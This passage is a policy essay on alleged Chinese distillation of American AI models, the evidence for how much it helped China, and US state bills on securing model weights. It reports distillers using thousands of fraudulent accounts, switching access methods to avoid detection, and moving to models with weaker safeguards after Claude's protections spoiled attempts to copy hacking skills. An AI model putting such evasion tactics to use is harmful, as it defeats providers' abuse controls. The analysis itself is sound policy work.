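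In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it knew of. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, operators affiliated with Alibaba allegedly used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5.

The July accusation concerned Kimi K3, a model Moonshot had just announced. On July 22, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, the best model Anthropic offers to the general public, to develop K3. He said that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist".

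Critics replied that the government had shown no evidence. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. This is a good reply to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable, because pre-training a model of that size takes far longer. It is a weaker reply to what Kratsios actually alleged, because developers add a teacher's examples late in training, sometimes in the last few weeks, and Moonshot could have been collecting answers from older Claude models for months. If Xian's dates are right, Fable probably contributed little to K3, but other American models may have contributed a good deal.

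American and Chinese officials also discussed the subject that month at a meeting in Chengdu, which AsiaOne described in November. The Americans warned that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific.

On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' central claim, that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and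 Grok since at least late 2024, and listed 18 American models, including Fable 5, that Moonshot had allegedly distilled for Kimi K2 and K3.

The advisory describes the companies' methods in detail. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, and StepFun spread requests across pools of its employees' accounts. The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes, this falls short of saying that the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

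Anthropic published new counts the same month. The daily averages below are calculated from the published counts, assuming "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
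| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's total overlaps with the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic announced in June, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on September 30.

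### What 151 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic counted exchanges and not tokens, so the amount of text depends on how long an exchange is. If the average is 2,000 tokens, then Alibaba collected

151 million × 2,000 ≈ 300 billion tokens.

Alibaba said in 2025 that it had pre-trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Three hundred billion tokens is 0.8% of that. The average of 2,000 tokens an exchange is a guess, and long coding sessions can run to many times that, but even at an average of 10,000 the total would be about 4% of the pre-training data.

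Pre-training takes trillions of tokens, but in post-training a much smaller number of good examples can change a model's behavior a lot. For post-training, Alibaba's exchanges look like a very large dataset. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples when it distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones in January 2025, and Alibaba's exchanges number almost 190 times that. The Shanghai researchers published a paper based on 10,750 examples.

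Not every exchange became a training example, though. Moonshot's count seems to include requests that it passed on from customers, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period. It certainly saved some of these, but may not have saved the rest. Zhipu used most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it over ten days in June to clean up reasoning it had already collected. A developer may also discard most of what it gathers because the answers are wrong, repetitive or too easy. A million hard problems with verified solutions could be more useful than a hundred million routine chats, and an outsider can't tell which a company ended up with.

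Distillation at this volume is cheap. Anthropic's list price for output from the Opus models that Alibaba targeted is $25 per million tokens, so 300 billion tokens would cost about $7.5 million. Gray-market resellers charge a fraction of the list price. Training a frontier model costs so much more that a developer would distill for even a modest improvement.

### The advocates' answers

CNBC reported that Garry Tan of Y Combinator said "I would do nothing" about distillation. This is a view about policy, and he could hold it while thinking that distillation is unfair or harmful.

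One argument for doing nothing is that the remedies have drawbacks. The three agencies suggested that American companies quietly give worse answers to customers they suspect of distilling. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would get a worse product and be unable to find out why. Toner told the Senate that companies have to trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Lawfare doubted that the White House plan would frighten Chinese developers much.

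But defenses seem to have some effect. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to distill Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, and gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker protection. A developer that protects only its own model may just send the distiller to a competitor. This supports joint action by American companies and weighs against Tan's advice.

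Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, distinguishes open source from Chinese AI. A company can publish weights without distilling another company's model, as Google does with Gemma, and a company that distills can keep the resulting model private. Restrictions on open weights would therefore affect many developers who have done nothing wrong, and would miss distillers who don't release their weights. The distinction is correct, and it lets Casado treat covert Chinese distillation as a real problem while defending open models.

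The advocates' firms have accepted that distillation can be theft. Both a16z and Y Combinator did so by signing the July letter on open weights, which defended distillation only as a technique. Sequoia went further and wanted tighter identity checks, disruption of the proxy services and more enforcement. The government agrees with them about the technique itself. In the same post that accused Moonshot, Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. Palihapitiya, who complained of a "China boogeyman", instead emphasized the accusers' motives, though investors who want cheap models have motives too.

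Critics also say the American developers have no standing to complain, because they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. CyberScoop pointed out that the companies in the advisory face lawsuits from artists, authors and news organizations over this practice. Sequoia put the point more kindly, writing that without training on the open web "we would have no leading AI at all."

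The comparison is uncomfortable for the American companies. Their conduct looks worse than distillation in that the books and articles they used had copyright owners and a model's answers don't, but better in that a developer copying a public web page usually hasn't promised its author anything, while a distiller breaks terms it agreed to, often under a false name. An AI company can consistently object to the broken promise and the fraud, but it would have trouble objecting to the learning itself if it also maintains that a model takes nothing from a novelist by learning from the novel.

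The charge may show that the word "theft" is unfair, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless to the United States in its race with China. Even if two companies have both treated authors badly, it may matter a great deal to Washington which of them ends up with the better model.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The agencies use "core" to describe how Chinese companies work. It doesn't follow that distillation is the main reason for the companies' success, because a company can depend on a practice without owing its success mainly to it.

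Their account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. SecureWorld reports that, according to the advisory, the campaign contributed to the training of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and that its targets included Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those four models came out. They may have helped with the updated versions that DeepSeek released later in 2025 under the same names, but not with the R1 that alarmed Washington in January. The reported targets also include several variants of GPT-4, some of which are old enough to have been used for the original releases.

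The agencies called DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. The figure is incomplete, and DeepSeek's own report had said that it covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Judging by the prices above, the distilled data may have been one of the smaller omissions, unless the agencies meant what DeepSeek would have spent to develop the same skills itself.

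That second cost could be large. DeepSeek measured something close to it in its R1 paper, using its own model as the teacher. Its researchers trained two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. One copy practiced on mathematics and coding problems through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the program rewards the successful ones. It scored 47.0% on a hard mathematics competition. The other copy trained on R1's answers, which took much less computing power, and scored 72.6%. The researchers concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

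This is good evidence that distillation can work very well, at least when the teacher is far ahead. R1 was about twenty times the size of its student. A model like Kimi K3, which is already nearly as good as its teacher, has less to learn from it. Imitation alone also wouldn't explain why K3 beat closed American models on some benchmarks.

Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, reads the public research as evidence that distillation plays a smaller role than "core" suggests. The Chinese companies have published much original work. DeepSeek developed the reinforcement learning method behind R1, and developers elsewhere adopted it. Shen reported that some researchers responded to the White House by pointing to K3's technical innovations. But published papers are a biased sample, because a company that had relied on thousands of fake accounts would leave that out of its technical report.

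The Reuters documents show that Chinese developers are open about some of their distillation. In the account AsiaOne carried, Alibaba researchers described in April 2025 how they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers at the food-delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to get low-cost AI into factories, but do not tell companies to distill American models. This establishes that distillation is common, but most of the examples concern small models built for particular tasks, and they reveal little about what made the best Chinese models good.

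Reuters found only opinions on how much distillation has helped China narrow the gap. An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side would benefit from being believed. Just Security is probably right that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside, because it depends on the skill being copied, the design of the student model and how well the distilling company uses what it collects.

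Some of the disagreement may arise because people are measuring distillation's contribution against different things. Sequoia suggests that distillation could account for a small share of what a Chinese model can do but a meaningful share of its advantage over American open models. Suppose that Chinese researchers and chips take a model 95% of the way to the frontier and distilled examples supply another 3%. Those examples are a trivial part of the model but close more than half of the remaining gap. The American official could be describing how much of the gap distillation closes, while the two insiders are describing how much it contributes to the whole model.

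In September Anthropic warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivaled Claude Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry. Yet Anthropic had seen no attempt to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't available to the general public. Zhipu apparently reached a similar level of ability without copying the model it matched. It did have another American company's best model to learn from, so the case doesn't show that Zhipu could have done this without an American model. But it suggests that keeping one dangerous model away from the public won't keep its abilities from China for long.

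Better evidence may come from how Chinese models perform as American companies get better at hiding their models' reasoning. If distillation were the main source of Chinese progress, Chinese models should fall further behind. Anthropic strengthened its filters when it launched Fable 5 and added another protection with Fable 5.1. In early December, Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open model was about three months behind, which shows no sign of a growing gap. But that model may have been trained on data from before the new protections, so it will probably take another release or two to tell whether the gap is growing.

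On current evidence, distillation has probably saved Chinese developers months of work on coding, tool use and reasoning, but they would probably still be serious competitors without it. Toner came to much the same view in April, before the largest of the counts. The new figures make distillation look more widespread than it did then, but they don't measure how much Chinese companies gained from it.

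### American companies that train on Chinese models

American developers also learn from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. Sequoia cites an estimate that Qwen's share of new models adapted from open ones rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. According to a16z, every competitive open model that the coding company Sourcegraph tested for its own use traced back to a Chinese developer.

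Some American developers use Chinese models as teachers. Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently but started the post-training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This is distillation in the same technical sense as anything Alibaba did, which supports the advocates' view that the technique is ordinary. But Thinking Machines had permission, which the Chinese companies allegedly lacked. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, so Thinking Machines needed no false accounts.

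If the accusations against Moonshot are true, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have originally come from Claude or GPT. Thinking Machines would have needed Anthropic's consent to train on Claude's answers, but it could lawfully train on the answers of a Chinese model that had allegedly been trained on Claude's without that consent. Sequoia objects that American startups have to wait for Chinese developers to release abilities that American companies invented. If Beijing stopped the releases, existing products would keep working but gradually fall behind.

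Sequoia proposes that frontier developers sell verified companies in America and allied countries the right to train on frontier models' answers. The access could lag behind the newest models, exclude dangerous skills in biology and hacking, and be subject to audits. Frontier developers might well refuse, since they would be selling competitors the means to undercut them and they have to recover what they spend on research. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that, if the claims of distillation hold, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", and a low price for training rights would leave the closed developers with much of that bill. Sequoia suggests that the government could make such access a condition of major federal AI contracts if no voluntary market develops.

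## Laws that would have required protection against theft

Accelerationists have fought state bills that contained security rules, and their reasons are some of the best evidence of how much they care about theft. a16z and Y Combinator campaigned against California's SB 1047 in 2024. Leading the Future spent millions of dollars to defeat Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, has a weaker security rule and is now in force.

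### What the bills required

SB 1047 had the strictest rule. It required a developer to put "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before starting to train a covered model, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The protections had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", which the bill defined as adversaries with the skill and resources to get inside an organization's systems, stay there and take information out. This definition fits a foreign intelligence service.

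The rule covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantial further training of such a model. Developers had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. If someone stole a model's weights and the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, the developer had 72 hours to tell the state attorney general.

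The attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to comply, or to fine it up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the maximum fine would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. A fine required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Theft of property counted as harm, so a developer whose carelessness let a spy steal its model's weights might have had to pay.

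Another provision would have affected Chinese developers more directly, by requiring companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify any customer that used enough capacity to train a covered model. That would have made it harder for a Chinese company to train on American chips under a false name.

*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the clause about sophisticated attackers the bill's biggest flaw and warned that the bill would give Chinese companies an edge. No company could promise to keep out a state that made theft a top priority, as RAND had said that year. But the bill would have required only reasonable protection, and a court could have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care by comparing its security plan with those of companies that had similar models.

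Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. The California State Senate presented the bill as a way to turn AI companies' voluntary promises on safety and security into law. In 2023 the leading developers had promised the White House to invest in protecting "unreleased model weights", and SB 53 uses the same phrase.

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a plan that describes, among other things, how it keeps insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights. This requirement probably covers closed models that customers already use through an API, because their weights remain unreleased.

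The developer chooses how strong the plan is. Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded states that specifically target the company, and a plan with the same exclusion would probably satisfy SB 53. Customers and journalists can still compare a published plan with other companies' plans, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its plan. But a developer is allowed to black out parts of the plan to protect its cybersecurity, and outsiders may need those parts most to judge the plan.

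New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. The version in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required large developers to carry out a written plan with reasonable protections against unauthorized access, "including by sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced the bill's security rule with California's, which is no more specific about what counts as good security. New York does require developers to describe their practices "in detail", according to the text published by the New York State Senate (2026).

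| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force | Replaced in March 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Developers covered | Those training a model with over $100 million of computing | Those with a very large model and over $500 million in revenue | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
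| Security duty | Reasonable protection, including against sophisticated attackers | Publish and follow a plan for unreleased weights | Carry out a plan with reasonable protection, including against sophisticated attackers | Publish and follow a detailed plan for unreleased weights |
| Theft of weights that must be reported | Theft that raises the risk of a catastrophe, within 72 hours | Theft that causes death or injury, within 15 days | Theft that shows an increased risk of a catastrophe, within 72 hours | Theft that causes death or injury, within 72 hours |
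| Highest fine | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computing | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The reporting rules differ most in the case that matters for the race with China, where a developer discovers that a Chinese agent has copied its best unreleased model but nobody has been hurt. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would probably have required the developer to tell the state within three days, because a hostile government would now have a dangerous model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't require a report unless the theft kills or injures someone, which espionage rarely does in a way a company could trace.

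None of the bills did much about other ways to acquire American AI. Their security requirements protected models, so a spy who took only a training method, as the intruder at OpenAI may have done in 2023, would not have triggered a report. The bills also don't clearly cover distillation. SB 1047 required protection against "unauthorized access" and "misuse", which might have covered thousands of accounts opened under false names, but SB 53's security clause mentions only weights.

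The original RAISE Act defined distillation and treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. A Chinese company that distilled Claude and offered the result in New York could have come under the act, provided it had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total. The act would have required the company to take safety precautions with its model, but did not forbid distilling another company's model.

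### What a16z and Y Combinator objected to

Y Combinator sent California lawmakers a letter against SB 1047 in June 2024, and about 140 startups signed it. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* lists four complaints from the letter: developers could be liable for other people's misuse of their models, the computing threshold was arbitrary, a required "kill switch" could amount to a ban on open-source AI, and the bill was vague. The duty to guard models against theft was not among them. Y Combinator and the startups also asked for rules no more burdensome than those for earlier technologies, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

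a16z did object to the security duty, though only in passing. In a 14-page letter to Wiener on August 2, 2024, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) included the cybersecurity protections in a list of obligations that it called "expensive and burdensome", especially for startups. The firm gave much more space to the cost thresholds, a certification that officers had to sign under penalty of perjury, the kill switch and the treatment of open models. It also argued that the bill interfered unconstitutionally with commerce between states, and that existing law already punished people who made biological weapons or launched large cyberattacks.

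Two of the firm's arguments were about security. a16z warned that criminals could exploit a kill switch as easily as regulators could use it, much like a back door in encryption. It also feared that competitors or "bad actors" could use public records requests to get proprietary information from a developer's audit reports. Both worries are reasonable, and the second shows that the firm did think some AI secrets were worth keeping.

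The final bill dealt with several of these complaints. It exempted audit reports from records requests, limited the shutdown rule to models the developer still controlled, and dropped the reference to perjury. But it still regulated developers, which was a16z's most basic objection.

In the letter, a16z mentioned China twice, first to say that Chinese companies were catching up quickly and later to warn that California might drive developers to China. It did not consider whether requiring American developers to protect their models from spies might slow China down. Someone mainly worried about Chinese theft could have asked Wiener to keep the security clause and delete the rest.

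In an open letter a month earlier, SafeSecureAI's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener invited both firms to send detailed proposals and said that neither had done so. But his letter didn't mention theft either, although it described the bill's other provisions at length. Both sides were arguing about whether developers should be held responsible for catastrophes, and the security clause was a minor part of that argument.

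Companies fighting a bill also have little reason to praise the parts they like, because praise makes the bill easier to pass. The letters therefore show that theft was a low priority for a16z and Y Combinator in 2024, but not that either firm wanted developers to have weak security.

There is less evidence on the RAISE Act. Leading the Future argued that bills like it would help China, even though the version lawmakers had passed contained a strong rule against theft. The group's stated complaint was about state regulation in general. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes to the act followed pressure from the technology industry, but that doesn't establish that anyone lobbied against the security rule in particular. The industry may have wanted New York to copy California's law, with weaker protection against theft as a side effect.

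In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the original RAISE Act to SB 53 because the RAISE Act required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, while SB 53 mainly required them to publish their plans. The group also wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards. A sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, still described the weakened RAISE Act as making developers use cybersecurity "to prevent model theft".

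### Whether a security rule can fit the principle of regulating use

a16z holds that governments should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, explained the principle on a January 2026 podcast, AI + a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), with the example of malware. Creating malicious software isn't itself a crime, he said, because people who test computers for weaknesses use much of the same code. The crime is using it to break into somebody's computer, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes. He thought AI models were similar, since nobody can tell from a model alone whether its owner will do good or harm.

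Casado, who appeared on the same episode, allowed an exception. He thought lawmakers might reasonably restrict a way of building AI if somebody showed that it created a danger that ordinary computers don't, such as a system nobody could contain. He said nobody had shown this, and cited Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, for the view that measuring the added risk of AI is still an open research problem.

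A rule about guarding weights is hard to classify as a regulation of either use or development. It governs how a developer stores a model, but the developer can still choose the model's design, data and training method. Similarly, requiring warehouses to lock up explosives isn't usually considered a restriction on chemistry. SB 1047 came closer to regulating development because it required security before training could start, but lawmakers could write a rule that applied only once a model had weights valuable enough to steal.

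In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) called AI models neutral tools, "no different than databases", and wanted no liability at all for the people who build them. If models are like databases, a legal duty to guard them would be ordinary, because companies that keep databases already have security duties. California requires businesses that hold certain personal information about its residents to protect it with reasonable security, but doesn't tell them how to write database software.

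The comparison isn't perfect, because data security laws mainly protect the people whose details are in the database. When a spy steals a model, the first victim is the developer, which already has a commercial reason to prevent theft, so a rule is useful only if that reason isn't strong enough.

A developer's own interest in preventing theft may well not be enough to make it pay for better security. Suppose the security costs $200 million and cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 20%. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the improvement saves it only $100 million on average, so the company won't pay for it. But if the same theft would cost the whole country $10 billion, the improvement is worth $1 billion nationally. These numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks a Chinese victory in AI would be a disaster should expect the country's loss to be far larger than the company's.

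Punishing the wrongdoer, as Ramaswamy prefers, also works poorly against foreign spies. The United States could try Linwei Ding because he was in California. It can indict an officer of the Ministry of State Security in Beijing, but it will probably never arrest him. When the government can't arrest the thief, the remaining option is to make the theft harder, and only the developer and its suppliers can take most of the measures that would do so.

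Two other objections from a16z are weaker against a security rule than against a safety law. The podcast guests complained that nobody can define AI well enough to regulate its development. Model weights are much easier to define, and SB 53 defines them in one sentence as the numbers that training adjusts. Midha objected that a computing threshold goes out of date as smaller models catch up with larger ones. That is a problem for a law meant to cover every dangerous model, but it matters less for a security rule, because a spy usually wants the best model available and the largest developers are most likely to have it.

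Casado's exception may also apply. The theft of a closed model that is far better at hacking than other models could add a lot of risk, and the evidence for such gaps has grown since he spoke in January.

The principle does give a16z a good reason to oppose security rules for open models. SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent "unsafe post-training modifications" of a covered model, and a company that publishes its weights can't do that. The wording could be read to limit this duty to versions the developer still controlled, but an open developer might not want to risk $10 million on that reading. A rule that covered only weights a company chooses to keep private would avoid the problem.

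### Security measures the advocates have backed

In his 2024 interview, Midha demanded "AI security over safety". He meant that the government should help people defend themselves against attackers who use AI for things like targeted phishing and deepfakes, and should spend more on defensive AI. These are security measures, but they are not aimed at theft. Better defensive tools might also help a developer catch intruders on its own network, but he didn't propose any protection for model weights.

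David Sacks, who opposed safety regulation, is the clearest example of an accelerationist supporting protection against theft. He was one of three officials who signed the introduction to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for defense, security and intelligence agencies to work with leading American developers to protect their AI from hackers and insiders. It also called for a center through which operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI security threats. Midha praised the plan, but for its support of open models.

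The plan offered developers voluntary help, so it fits the accelerationists' outlook better than SB 1047 did. Federal agencies know things about Chinese intelligence that no company or state government does, and a warning about a particular spy could do more to prevent theft than a year of audits. But a developer that doesn't want to spend money on security doesn't have to change anything.

House members from both parties proposed something similar in June 2025. Their Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the National Security Agency write a playbook for defending the most capable AI against theft by foreign adversaries. Developers would not have to follow the playbook, so a16z's complaints about liability, audits and kill switches would not apply to the bill.

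Congress went further with military suppliers. The defense authorization act that became law in December 2025 directed the Pentagon to draw up cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys, including the weights, and to write those standards into its contracts. This is close to what Khosla suggested in his argument with Andreessen, and it leaves the companies in private hands. The standards don't apply to a startup with no military customers. But a developer could also avoid them by turning down Pentagon business, and its weights would be just as attractive to China.

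Federal policy has put the state security rules at some risk. A December 2025 executive order set a policy against burdensome state AI laws, and in January 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to challenge them. The law firm Alston & Bird thought state requirements on testing, design and training could conflict with the order. The clauses on weights are a less obvious target, but they are part of the same published plans, so a decision against those plans could remove them too.

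a16z's position on who should regulate would allow a federal replacement. Perault gave national security as one of his reasons for leaving rules about building models to Congress. Protecting weights from foreign spies is an even better candidate for federal law, since California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, has no counterintelligence service. An accelerationist could ask Congress to override the state laws and keep one duty from SB 1047, the requirement that the largest developers take reasonable precautions against sophisticated thieves. That would still be regulation, but it would meet the complaint about fifty different regimes and leave startups alone.

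## Whether the claims contradict each other

Hardly any accelerationists have asked Congress for a security rule, and their critics find this inconsistent. The critics argue that if China is so dangerous that America can't delay a few days for safety tests, it is dangerous enough to justify a few days' delay to keep Chinese spies out.

Alexander made a similar complaint about chips in Astral Codex Ten, asking why so many people who panic over safety regulation ignore or defend the sale of advanced chips to China, which would shrink America's lead far more than regulation would. He concluded that their views did not come from a sober analysis of the race, and that the safety movement was convenient to blame. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* rejects his conclusion about regulation but agrees with him on this point, and sees "a lot of motivated reasoning"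 among the critics of AI safety.

### Contradiction, double standards and neglect

Critics who call the position inconsistent may mean that its claims can't all be true. On the face of it they can, since a person can fear a Chinese lead and also think that no security would keep China out. These beliefs conflict only if the person also thinks that a security rule would preserve more of the American lead than it would lose, and no prominent accelerationist seems to have said that.

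The critics may instead mean that accelerationists apply unequal standards of evidence. Ramaswamy and Perault want proof that open models add to existing risks before the government restricts those models, but a16z does not seem to have ever published an estimate of how much a safety law would slow American developers. Andreessen also treats evidence that security is poor as evidence that better security would fail.

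The mildest version of the charge is selective emphasis. In its letter on SB 1047, a16z warned about driving developers to China but did not discuss Chinese spies. That is partly excusable, since no one can campaign on every issue and a firm that invests in startups will naturally focus on them. The omission is harder to excuse in Andreessen, who claimed to rank the dangers by size when he called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of all.

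### A rough model of a security rule

A little arithmetic helps to identify the beliefs that would let someone fear a Chinese lead and still oppose a security rule. Let p be the chance each year that China steals a leading American model, g the months of lead that the theft would cost, s the share of thefts that the rule would prevent, and c the months of progress that the rule would cost American developers each year. The rule protects the lead if

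s × p × g > c.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the model. Suppose p is 0.3, g is 5 months, s is 0.4 and c is 0.25 months. The rule then saves 0.4 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.6 months of lead a year, or about 18 days, and loses about a week. With the other numbers unchanged, the rule is worth having if it stops more than one theft in six.

Each of the accelerationists' defenses amounts to changing one of these numbers.

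| Belief | Changed number | Lead saved per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the defenses | None | 0.6 months | 0.25 months |
| Security hardly ever stops China (futility) | s = 0.05 | 0.075 months | 0.25 months |
| A stolen model barely helps China (diffusion) | g = 1 | 0.12 months | 0.25 months |
| Security rules slow research badly (compliance) | c = 1 | 0.6 months | 1 month |

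Anyone who sincerely holds one of the last three beliefs can oppose the rule without contradiction. The belief may still be false.

The figure for g, five months, is the most generous to the rule because it measures the loss on the day of the theft. If the thief takes one set of weights and does not return, the advantage shrinks as China's own models improve, and the average loss over the following year is about one month. The rule would then save about 0.12 months, half of what it loses. A figure near five makes sense only if the thief returns for each new model, takes training methods as well, or uses the stolen model to speed up China's own research. On this ground, an accelerationist has a respectable case against a burdensome rule if they expect thefts to be isolated, but not if they believe in nightly downloads.

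Strange Loop Canon gives the compliance argument some support. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 people, or 2.5%, but the post argues that it slows the business by much more than that because other employees have to coordinate with it. More compliance might also put off the ambitious young researchers AI companies want to hire. The post concedes that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth the delay. The post doesn't measure the delay, and a legal department deals with far more than one security rule, so the example shows that c could be larger than the direct expense but not by how much.

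*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a member of Apollo Research, gives more specific evidence about security. If protection were strong enough to stop a state, researchers would have to wait for approval before running experiments or using new tools. They could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues, and they might not be allowed to use the newest models to speed up their work. The essay argues that many people in AI strongly underestimate this slowdown, and that it might slow safety research more than other research, because so much safety research consists of probing the most capable model available.

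Stricter security rules cause longer delays. Requiring developers to limit access to their weights and watch for large transfers might delay them by a week a year, while requiring them to be ready for the full effort of Chinese intelligence might delay them by months. Even if the second rule is too slow, that is no reason to reject the first. The Apollo essay itself supports strong security despite its drawbacks, and argues that partial security is worthwhile even if the best spies can get past it. Fewer groups could then steal a model, and a state that stole one would at least want to keep it away from terrorists.

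### The copying objection

A belief that gives someone a reason not to worry about theft can also weaken the case against regulation. The clearest example is the belief that China copies whatever America does, which implies that China will slow down if America does.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI knowledge leaks so readily that racing ahead often helps competitors. They write, "The faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will develop comparable systems." Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but its release proved that the approach could succeed, and other developers turned their efforts to it. DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

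*America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, made the reverse argument. It responded to "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI down if it starts to advance beyond human control. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers had signed the petition. The essay asked whether America needed China's agreement at all to slow down. It noted that some people who say China would overtake an America that slowed down also say Chinese models depend on copying American ones. If they do, slowing American models might slow both countries. The essay called this speculation and proposed measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from American ones.

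Suppose China trails the United States by seven months, its average lag since 2023, and a law delays American developers by one month.

- If Chinese developers make progress entirely on their own, the lead falls to six months and stays there.
- If they only copy, the lead also falls to six months at first. But about half a year later they reach the point where the Americans paused, have nothing new to copy for a month, and fall seven months behind again.
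- If copying supplies half of their progress, the Americans regain about half of the lost month.

The more China copies American research, the less a short American delay matters. The claim that China downloads this research every night is in tension with the claim that a safety law would give China the lead. If the nightly downloads do happen, a law that slows America by a week will also slow China by almost a week, starting the next day.

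The objection is much weaker for a long pause. A country that only copies others can catch up with them at most. But China also has capable researchers, and a pause of several years would give them time to go beyond what China had copied.

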